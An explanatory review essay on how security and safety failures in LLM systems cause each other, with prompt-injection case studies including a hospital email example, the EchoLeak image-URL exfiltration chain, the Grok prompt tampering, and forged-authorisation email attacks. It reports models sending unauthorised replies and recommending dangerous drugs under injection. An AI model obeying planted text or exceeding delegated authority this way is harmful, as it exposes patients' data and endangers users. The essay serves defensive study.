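# Do security failures and safety failures in LLM systems cause each other, and should they be studied together?

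## What counts as a safety failure and what counts as a security failure

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People usually use one as part of an LLM system, which also includes the software, data, tools and permissions around the model. These may include a chat window, a search engine, a company's files and an email account. Such a system can harm people, for instance by giving a patient wrong medical advice. Outsiders can also break into it, steal data from it or take control of it. Engineers call protection against harm safety and protection against break-ins security. The two fields developed largely apart, but LLM systems have brought them together because a break-in can lead to harm and a model's mistake can make a break-in possible. Researchers disagree about how closely the two kinds of failure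 depend on each other and whether the same people should study both. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they draw the line between safety and security in at least three ways, so the same incident can be a safety failure under one definition and a security failure under another.

### How LLM systems work and how people attack them

The model receives all its input as one sequence of text, made up of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any documents, web pages or emails the system has fetched. The model continues that text, and the surrounding software then shows the continuation to the user or, in an agent, acts on it. An agent is an LLM system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or deleting files, over several steps. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes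 the orchestrator, the component that converts the model's text into a command another program can run.

That ability to act is the one important difference between agents and earlier generative models, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent may already have sent its bad answer in an email. The damage an agent can do depends on its granted authority, meaning the actions that the user or operator has allowed it to take. Security engineers therefore try to follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a system only the authority its task requires. Bengio and colleagues list this rule first among their ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

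Developers use alignment training to try to make a model follow their intentions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers call it misalignment when a model still pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an LLM system treats as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives in a web page, email or file. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is often the victim of an indirect injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores job applications. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve the candidate, and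 the model follows it. This works because a model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates an instruction from a passage that looks like one. A database engine processes commands and stored data differently, so a programmer can keep them apart permanently. Developers can add training meant to make a model ignore injected instructions, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever stop the attack completely.

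Security specialists classify breaches by which of three properties they violate. The standard definitions are in US federal law (govinfo, *§ 3552. Definitions*). Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent that leaks a user's credit card number from its memory has failed in confidentiality. Planting false entries in that memory violates integrity, and an endless loop makes the agent unavailable. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, gives the general definition that computer scientists use, in which a security policy divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and a breach is any entry into an unauthorised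 state.

Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international standard on safety, a system is safe when it carries no intolerable risk. The size of a risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A system's owner can write its security policy, but as Singhal points out, society's values determine which risks are tolerable.

A system can do what its makers want and still be unsafe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers require it to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. The car could meet the designers' requirement and still cause a crash. For the same reason, alignment training does not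 by itself make an LLM system safe, even when it succeeds.

### Three ways of drawing the line

An invented case helps to compare the definitions. A hospital gives its staff an email assistant that can open incoming mail, look up patient records and send messages. An outsider sends the hospital an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a certain patient's record to an outside address. A nurse asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The assistant treats the hidden text as an instruction, fetches the record and sends it. Some weeks later, the patient's employer obtains the diagnosis and dismisses the patient.

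Engineers often use intent to draw the line, treating accidents as safety failures and attacks as security failures. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as "the property of an AI system to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes" to people, institutions or the environment, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's ability to withstand "intentional attacks", so that it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability even when adversaries target its data, algorithms or operations. Their best argument for this distinction is that it helps engineers choose the right tool. If noise may garble a message, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver will notice when the two no longer match. A checksum doesn't protect against a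 person who alters the message, because that person can compute a new one, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

By this distinction, the hospital's leak is a security failure, and Lin and colleagues classify the theft of patient records that way. The dismissal is harder to classify. If the outsider meant to hurt the patient, a definition of safety that covers only unintended harm excludes it. Yet Lin and colleagues also write that when an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes, the crash is a safety failure. The definition and this example are consistent only if "unintended" means unintended by the developers. Safety then includes the results of attacks, so intent no longer separates it from security.

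If no outsider had been involved and the assistant had picked the wrong address by mistake, the patient would lose just as much, but the leak would count as a safety failure instead of a security failure. US law does not make this distinction, because § 3552 defines an "incident" as an event that jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, or that violates a security policy, whether or not an attacker is involved.

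It is sometimes unclear whether an incident involved an attacker. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes casual users who provoke a model out of curiosity or for amusement, and cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day after users goaded it into posting abuse. Many of those users were amusing themselves and did not intend to compromise anything. It seems wrong to call the episode an accident, since they provoked it on purpose, but calling it an attack would put them in the same category as someone who steals medical records.

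Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by what needs protection. Safety means "preventing harm that a system might inflict upon the external environment", and security means "protecting the system itself against harm and exploitation from malicious external actors". Khlaaf had drawn almost the same line a year earlier, but described the threat to the system as only "often-adversarial" and said it may come from conditions as well as people, so a security failure does not strictly require a malicious actor.

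The hospital's case involves both a security failure and a safety failure. The record is an asset inside the system, and it loses its confidentiality as soon as the email leaves. That is a security failure even if the outside address is dead and nobody opens the message. The leak also becomes a safety failure because the dismissal harms the patient, who is outside the system. Qi and colleagues describe this causal chain, from a compromised property of the system to abnormal behaviour to damage in the world, and note that the later steps "can (but not necessarily)" follow.

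Critics of jailbreak research often say that a model tricked into explaining how to build a bomb gives naive, impractical answers, so no one is in danger. Qi and colleagues reply that refusal is a property the system was supposed to keep, so an attacker who breaks it has caused a security failure even if the answer is useless. Both sides can be right under this distinction, because the jailbreak is a security failure that has not so far led to a safety failure.

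In *SoK*, a survey of models that handle images and sound as well as text, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) distinguish safety failures from security failures by whether the threat is at the level of the model or the system. They argue that intent is not a very useful criterion in security research, because most threat models there (statements of who might attack, what they can do and what must be protected) already assume malice. They propose that "model-level threats should be viewed as manifestations of safety failures", which makes a jailbreak a safety failure however hostile the user is. They add that "security threats must be addressed at the system level", where models exchange information with email, files, web services and other agents. For example, an indirect prompt injection through a web page or an email can make an agent leak information even when each component is safe on its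 own.

That closely describes the hospital case, so the leak is a security failure. The dismissal has no separate category, because this distinction depends on where the weakness is, not on who gets hurt. One could also split the event differently. The model treated a stranger's text as an order, which looks like a fault in the model and hence a safety failure. The assistant's access to records and outgoing mail then turned that mistake into a breach of the system. Sun and colleagues accept that some threats originate in the model and do their damage in the system. On that reading, the safety failure causes the security failure, the reverse of what Qi and colleagues find in such a case.

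| Line drawn by | The leaked record | The patient's dismissal | Does one kind of failure cause the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, read strictly | Security failure | A result of the attack, so still a security matter | No |
| What is protected | Security failure | Safety failure | Yes, security failure leads to safety failure |
| Level | Security failure | No class of its own | Only if the model's mistake counts as a safety failure, which then leads to the security failure |

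The facts about the email are the same in every row. Someone who collects incidents to find out whether safety and security failures cause each other will therefore get a different count under each definition, even from the same evidence.

Broader definitions have the opposite problem, because they link safety and security failures automatically. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call a system safe if it is "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Under this definition, every security breach that hurts someone is also a safety failure. Ghosh and colleagues also list examples of harm from both sources, then say they will use the two terms interchangeably. Other researchers broaden security instead. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes the containment of potentially malicious AI agents in the field,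 so a misaligned agent is a security problem even without a human attacker. Cisco (2025), the network equipment maker, notes that the terms "remain inconsistently defined across researchers, policymakers, and practitioners" and offers its own definitions. It ties safety to ethics and human values, which comes close to equating safety with alignment, as Khlaaf had warned against doing.

### Working definitions and the test for a cascade

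From here on, a security failure is a breach of a system's confidentiality, integrity, availability or authorised control. The definition adds authorised control to the three classic properties because an agent compromised by prompt injection may be following an attacker's instructions before it has leaked, altered or blocked anything. A safety failure is system behaviour that harms people, organisations or their surroundings, with or without an attacker. These definitions classify failures by what is protected, regardless of intent, so an investigator can apply them from logs and consequences without first deciding whether a user was malicious. Intent still matters for choosing defences, and it leads the two fields to calculate risk differently.

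These definitions overlap, so a single event can be both a safety failure and a security failure. An analyst who records it as two events can wrongly conclude that one caused the other. A cascade therefore requires two distinct failures, one of which caused the other or made it more likely.

Two failures are distinct if either could have happened without the other. The hospital's leak and the dismissal are distinct because the record might have gone to an address that nobody reads, and the employer might have heard the diagnosis from a gossiping clerk instead. The leak also made the dismissal far more likely, so the case passes the test. It would not pass if the analyst named the patient's loss of privacy as the harm, because the disclosure of the record and the loss of privacy are the same event, described from the hospital's side and from the patient's.

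The clearest evidence that one failure causes another comes from running a system many times with the first failure present and many times with it blocked, then checking whether the second is rarer when the first is blocked. Finding both in the same incident is much weaker evidence, since a single weakness in the model can produce both a leak and bad advice without either causing the other.

The test excludes some published examples. Ghosh and colleagues list pairs of security failures and the safety harms that result. In one pair, an agent gains more privileges than it should have, then reads or changes protected data. But reading protected data without permission is itself a breach of confidentiality, so unless someone is harmed, both failures are security failures. Their pairing of prompt injection with a dangerous tool action is a better example, provided the action hurts someone.

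Several of the examples that Lin and colleagues give for the opposite direction, from safety to security, have a different problem because they describe flaws rather than failures. One is a model whose predictable biases propagandists can exploit, and another is a model so trusting that it falls for injected instructions. In the engineering vocabulary that Khlaaf recommends, a failure occurs when a system can no longer perform a required function or stay within its limits, and a fault may exist in the software for years before that happens. A trusting model that has not yet hurt anyone has had no safety failure, and when an attacker exploits it, the only failure is a security failure.

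Such flaws still connect the two fields, and this looser connection is called coupling. Safety and security are coupled when a change in one changes the other, for better or worse. Coupling can exist without any failure. If developers retrain a model to be more obliging and it becomes easier to hijack, its safety and security are coupled even if no one ever attacks it.

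## How a security breach leads to harmful output or leaked data

Prompt injection is the best-measured way for a security failure to lead to harm. An outsider uses text to take control of an LLM system, which then gives dangerous advice or sends private data to a stranger. Receiving the text does not guarantee either outcome, because several more things have to happen first.

### Four steps from untrusted text to harm

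The untrusted text has to reach the model (E, for exposure), the model has to follow it (F), the system around the model has to allow the resulting output or action (A), and someone has to come to harm (H). In the invented hospital case, the outsider's email arrived (E), the model obeyed it (F), the system allowed the record's release (A), and the patient was dismissed (H). The system lost authorised control at F and confidentiality at A, which are both security failures, and the safety failure came only at H.

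The probability of harm by this route is a product of four probabilities:

P(harm) = P(E) × P(F|E) × P(A|E,F) × P(H|E,F,A)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(F|E) is the probability that the model follows the text once the text has reached it. The formula is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact as long as the harm requires every step.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker can always get an email into the inbox, the model follows one such email in 20 (F), the system allows 40% of the resulting actions (A), and half of those hurt someone. Then P(harm) = 1 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01, or one injected email in a hundred. Four in five of the injections that the model follows do no harm, so a count of hijacks will be five times as large as a count of cases where someone is hurt. Better training that halves F only halves P(harm). If the hospital's engineers stop the assistant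 from sending anything outside, A and P(harm) both fall to zero for that action, although the model is as easy to fool as before.

The factors depend on each other. An attacker who learns that the assistant cannot send mail may ask for something it can still do, such as giving the nurse a false summary. The relevant value of A is therefore the one for the attacker's best remaining option, which may be much higher than the average over all actions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, similarly point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with the authority to write to a database.

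E varies just as widely. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. An agent that opens ordinary web pages will rarely encounter one, though Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. E is close to one when an attacker targets a particular victim, because anyone can send that victim an email.

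### Why models follow text that they should only read

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and used it to compromise real applications. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt.

Developers try to tell the model whom to obey. As Damianakis and Psounis describe it, the model should obey the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's message, and treat everything else only as information. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, text from a less trusted source, however authoritative it sounds, must not override text from a more trusted one.

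But the model learns this ranking from examples, and the software does not enforce it. Any part of the input can influence what the model writes next, and a model could not summarise a document that had no effect on its output. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but testing cannot establish that it never will, because there are too many possible inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), there are about 10^250 possible texts of only 50 tokens. Developers can measure how often a model resists known attacks, but they have to guess how often it resists others.

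Another difficulty is that legitimate data often contains instructions. A colleague's email may ask for a signature by Friday, and the user may well want the assistant to handle it. There are also attacks that contain no instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The approval is a factual claim rather than an instruction, so the assistant needs to know whether it is true. An assistant that ignores all such claims will be hard to fool, but it will also delay refunds that the department head did approve.

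*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba et al., 2026) groups prompt injection with an older kind of flaw, the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it into acting on their behalf. In the hospital case, the assistant was the deputy because it could open a patient's record and the outsider could not.

### Harmful output in medical advice

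*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, warns that a prompt injection might make a medical assistant disclose records or give dangerous advice. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) measured the risk of dangerous advice in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* by running the same consultations with and without an injection.

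The researchers wrote 12 scripted consultations and chose an inappropriate treatment for each. For a pregnant patient with nausea, it was thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. For patients with a headache or a cough, it was the opioid oxycodone. The researchers ran each script on three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), three times with a prompt injection and three times without, making 108 dialogues of each kind. The injection was hidden text that a program added to the patient's message in the third of six turns. In some scripts the text adapted to the patient's details, and in others it cited invented research. The researchers then checked whether the model recommended the inappropriate treatment in the fourth turn.

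The models made the bad recommendation in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4%) and, by the overall count, in 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini made it in every injected dialogue. Claude 3 Haiku made it in 30 of 36, and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, 75 of the 108 injected dialogues still contained the bad recommendation. Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide script on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five injected runs and five controls for each. The injection worked in 14 of 15 runs, and no control produced the bad recommendation. Five runs per model are too few to rank the models, but they show that larger models could fail too.

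This is good evidence of causation, because the paired dialogues differed in whether they contained the injection. The hijack and the bad advice are also distinct events, since Claude 3 Haiku sometimes gave safe advice despite the injection, and a few controls gave unsafe advice without one. The controls matter most for the opioid scripts, where 18 of 36 injected dialogues contained an inappropriate recommendation in the sixth turn, but so did 10 of 36 controls. More than half of those recommendations would probably have occurred without an attacker.

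The study provides less evidence about how likely such an attack is. Lee and colleagues fixed E at one by putting the text directly into the patient's message. In the test on larger models, code in the patient's browser inserted it before the message left the computer. An attacker with that much control over a browser could change the answer on the screen without involving the model. The result matters more if the same text also works from a retrieved document, which is much easier to plant. Lee and colleagues consider this route realistic but did not test it. The attack might succeed less often that way because developers train models to give less weight to text in documents than to users' messages.

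No real patients took part, so H is also unknown. It is not necessarily highest for the most dangerous drug, because patients cannot easily get thalidomide without a prescription, while anyone can buy red ginseng. The injected models recommended red ginseng in all 45 dialogues that tested it, including some in which the patient portrayed had cancer or was bleeding.

### Leaked data and the EchoLeak flaw

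EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim Labs found it. "Zero-click" means the victim does not have to open or click on anything.

The attack began when an employee received an ordinary-looking email from outside the company. When the employee later asked Copilot about a work matter, Copilot searched the company's data and could retrieve the email along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive information from the retrieved material, and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, and the request carried the information to the attacker.

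Microsoft had placed several controls along this path, and each had a gap. A filter for prompt injections missed the email because the email's instructions seemed to address its human recipient. Another control removed external links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every form of link. A third limited which sites the browser could load images from, but an approved Microsoft service forwarded requests to other sites. The model following the email's instructions was only one of several causes, so the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) proposes changes around the model, such as isolating untrusted text from other material and restricting what the model's output can trigger.

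Aim Labs showed that the attack could extract anything in the model's input, including chat history and retrieved files. No one is known to have used it against a real victim. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers published their report on 11 June. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" in its June entry in the flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). But the attack could also keep Copilot from mentioning the malicious email, so a victim might not have noticed anything. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that no customers were affected, and confidence in that conclusion depends on how much Microsoft could see in its own records.

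In EchoLeak, a loss of control led to a loss of confidentiality. Both are security failures, but there was no safety failure because there was no victim. If an attacker had stolen a company's personnel files and used them to blackmail someone, the blackmail would have been a safety failure caused by the security failures.

The programmer Simon Willison says the same kind of flaw has turned up in a dozen products. In a blog post on Ravia's account (Willison, 2025), he names three conditions that together make such a leak possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. The failure in the medical study required only untrusted text and a patient who might believe the answer. A company could therefore block every way to send data out and still have an assistant that gives its staff dangerous advice.

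### Breaches without an injection

On 14 May 2025, users of the social network X who asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, about baseball got answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one user who tried to confirm a pitcher's salary and received a discussion of attacks on white farmers.

xAI explained the episode in a statement that 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reproduces. At about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that the change had bypassed the company's review process and that xAI had reversed it. The strange answers stopped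 within a few hours.

Grok followed the new text as designed, because it came through the system prompt, which a model is supposed to obey. F was therefore close to one, and no amount of training against injections would have lowered it. Protection in this case depends on controlling who can edit the prompt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend guarding against insiders by dividing duties between people, keeping audit logs and requiring approval for changes. xAI promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* also reports an earlier unapproved change in February 2025.

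The evidence that the new prompt caused the answers is strong, because xAI identified an instruction that matched them. There is less evidence that the change was a security failure, because we have only xAI's word that nobody had authorised it, and xAI has an obvious reason to blame a rogue employee rather than a bad decision by management. An approved change would have produced the same answers without any breach. Spreading an inflammatory claim to people who had asked about sport plausibly harms the public, but no particular victim appears in the accounts.

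Data can also leak without the model following anyone's instructions. Many LLM systems search documents by turning text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning. Singh and colleagues describe how an eavesdropper who intercepts these numbers can reconstruct personal information from them. This attack doesn't involve the F step, so even a perfectly obedient and well-informed model would not prevent the leak.

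### How often injections succeed now

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. The security firm Gray Swan runs many of these tests and organised a large public competition in indirect injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse. Their co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI institutes.

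The table gives results for three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The tests use different attacks and tasks, so a lower number in one row does not mean that model is safer than one tested differently.

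| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Same, 10 attempts | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Same, 100 attempts | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with safeguards | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
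| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks in chat | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks through tools and content | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

Models have become harder to hijack. On the general test, Opus 5 fell for fewer than half as many attacks as Opus 4.8. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic calls it the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. The browser result of no failures in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the sample is small. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what an agent might meet, the result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

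In the Opus 4.5 rows, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and more than 99%. They are lower probably because attacks nearly always fail against some targets and succeed easily against others, so each additional attempt adds less. Even so, a low success rate per email can give an attacker who sends a hundred emails a high chance of succeeding at least once.

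The software around the model can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* reports that an attack combining known techniques succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a browser 8.0% of the time with no safeguards and 1.4% of the time with Anthropic's improved safeguards. The same safeguards cut the success rate against the weaker Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%, which is lower than the rate for Opus 4.5 with no safeguards.

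None of these percentages is a probability of harm. The tests supply the malicious text, so E equals 1. Many tests count an attack as successful when the agent makes a forbidden tool call, so their success rates cover F and part of A. Using such a rate as F in the formula and then multiplying by a separate estimate of A may count the same obstacle twice. The tests do not measure H, because they do not follow what would have happened to anyone afterwards.

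### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

In May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued that better training may never remove the problem. They drew on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether it is right to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it is shared. A doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist with the patient's consent, but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by supplying a false answer to one of them, such as a forged approval, that would make the action proper if it were true.

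Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker has forged it. The agent must therefore act with the same probability, p, in both. It wrongly acts on the forgery with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to one, so at least one of them is a half or more.

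Suppose, for example, that 1,000 requests arrive with approvals that the agent cannot check, and ten are forged. If the agent acts on all of them, it carries out ten attacks. If it refuses them all, it carries out none but blocks 990 honest requests. If it acts on a random tenth, on average it carries out one attack and blocks 891 honest requests. The agent can therefore always be secure if its owner accepts that it will be much less useful.

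Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how well agents respect what the user has delegated to them. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, where the sender either claimed that the assistant was already authorised to reply or merely said that an automated reply would be fine. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, acting as an email assistant, read each email under two kinds of user request. If the user asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing, and if the user asked for a reply, it should have sent one.

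When the user wanted a reply, Llama sent one in over 97% of cases. When the user wanted only a summary, it still sent a reply 54.0% of the time if the email contained the false claim and 49.8% of the time if it did not. The false claim added only about four percentage points, so most of the unwanted replies were the model's own mistakes. A researcher who looked only at the emails with false claims would have blamed the attacker for nearly all of them. A version of Llama with defence training sent even more unwanted replies, a side effect such training can have.

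Attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker could revise its emails after each failure. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write up to 45 emails for each of 150 scenarios to an assistant running on the same model. The user had again not authorised any reply, but the assistant sent one in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The best of the new emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. In the most common successful strategy, the email contained a forged message from the user, which the assistant treated as a real instruction.

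These results are worrying, but they are not examples of the impossibility in the proof. The user's real request came through a trusted channel and asked the assistant only to read. An assistant that accepted permission only from that channel would have correctly sent nothing. The developers had also told the assistant to act without asking the user first, which ruled out the simplest way of checking. The experiment shows that these models judge authority badly. Better training or stricter software might fix that, although a strict rule would cause trouble in offices where people give approval by email.

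Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the proof applies only where a genuine and a forged situation look the same to the agent, and they do not prove that such pairs exist in every system. An agent can tell the two apart by verifying a signature or asking the user a quick question, but if it asks too often, it no longer saves the user any work.

Clearer instructions can also help. In another of their experiments, an internal colleague's email asked the assistant to do one task it had authority to do and to send an outsider a message it had no authority to send. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the forbidden message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Handling several legitimate requests first also helped, but less evenly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried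 out 7.0% of requests that went beyond its authority, down from 29.9%, while GPT-5.4 carried out 24.5%, down from 36.2%. Neither experiment involved an attacker trying to deceive the model, so they show that some of the confusion is avoidable, but not how much of it a skilled attacker could restore.

Newer models offer some support for Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's prediction that, as models learned to resist familiar injections, attackers would turn to false claims about context. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card on the forum LessWrong, reports that resistance to indirect injection had improved but that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation that it could not verify. That weakness appeared in tests of the model's general behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about injection, but it suggests that good results on today's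 benchmarks could hide a vulnerability to false claims about context.

The most defensible version of their claim is that an agent will remain open to deception whenever it has to act on statements it cannot check. This does not establish how much harm follows. In their email experiments, an attack counted as successful once the assistant sent one unauthorised message, and many of those messages would only have confirmed that a document had arrived. The same mistake by an assistant that could transfer money might ruin someone. Qi and colleagues rightly added in 2024 that a breach can lead to harm but does not have to.

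## How a model's own errors lead to security breaches

EchoLeak began with an outsider's email, but a breach can also begin with the model's own mistake. An attacker sometimes exploits the mistake later, but a breach can also happen without an attacker. The danger grows with the model's autonomy. When a coding assistant only suggests software, a programmer decides whether to use it, whereas an agent on a long task may take more than a thousand actions before anyone looks at them.

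### Invented package names

Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish in public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. To install a package, a programmer types a command with its name, and the computer downloads whatever the registry holds under that name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, points out that anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and that neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

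LLMs sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, because an invented name can follow the same patterns as a real one. The mistake is harmless while nobody has registered the name, since the installation fails. But an attacker who knows which names models tend to invent can register one and publish malicious code under it. The next programmer who gets the same wrong answer may install that code. The attacker never has to contact the victim or tamper with the model. Seth Larson suggested the name "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

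In *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Some of the requests came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help, and an LLM wrote the rest. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended and open-source models invented 21.7%, which produced 205,474 different false names. An attacker needs names that come up repeatedly, and when the researchers ran the same requests ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time.

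In April 2026 Churilov gave the same requests to five newer models, which invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. The best model in the 2024 group had scored 3.59%, so commercial models had hardly improved. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five that anyone can download and run, scored 4.8%, so the gap between the best open and commercial models had closed. Weaker models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of Python packages on average. Supplying them with retrieved reference material cut this to 11.5%.

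These rates are hard to measure accurately. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave figures about a quarter higher, largely because programs often refer to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. For example, scikit-learn appears in code as "sklearn", which a simple check would count as an invented package.

Models are also bad at correcting a user who gets a package's name wrong. In an example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user with a deadline asked for help with an npm package that does not exist, and 16 of 17 models treated it as real. When asked about another nonexistent package, this one for cleaning up text that website visitors type in, the model with the lowest error rate in the study described it as a Microsoft product, which would make a programmer less likely to check.

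Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several companies at once. Four of the names were in a part of npm reserved for one organisation, so outsiders could not register them. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) is somewhat reassuring. In code that five newer models wrote for requests from real chat logs, 47 of 403 different Python modules were invented, but most of these mistakes looked like one-offs. The two findings are compatible. Churilov used almost 40,000 requests and so was more likely to find rare coincidences, but an attacker could search on the same scale.

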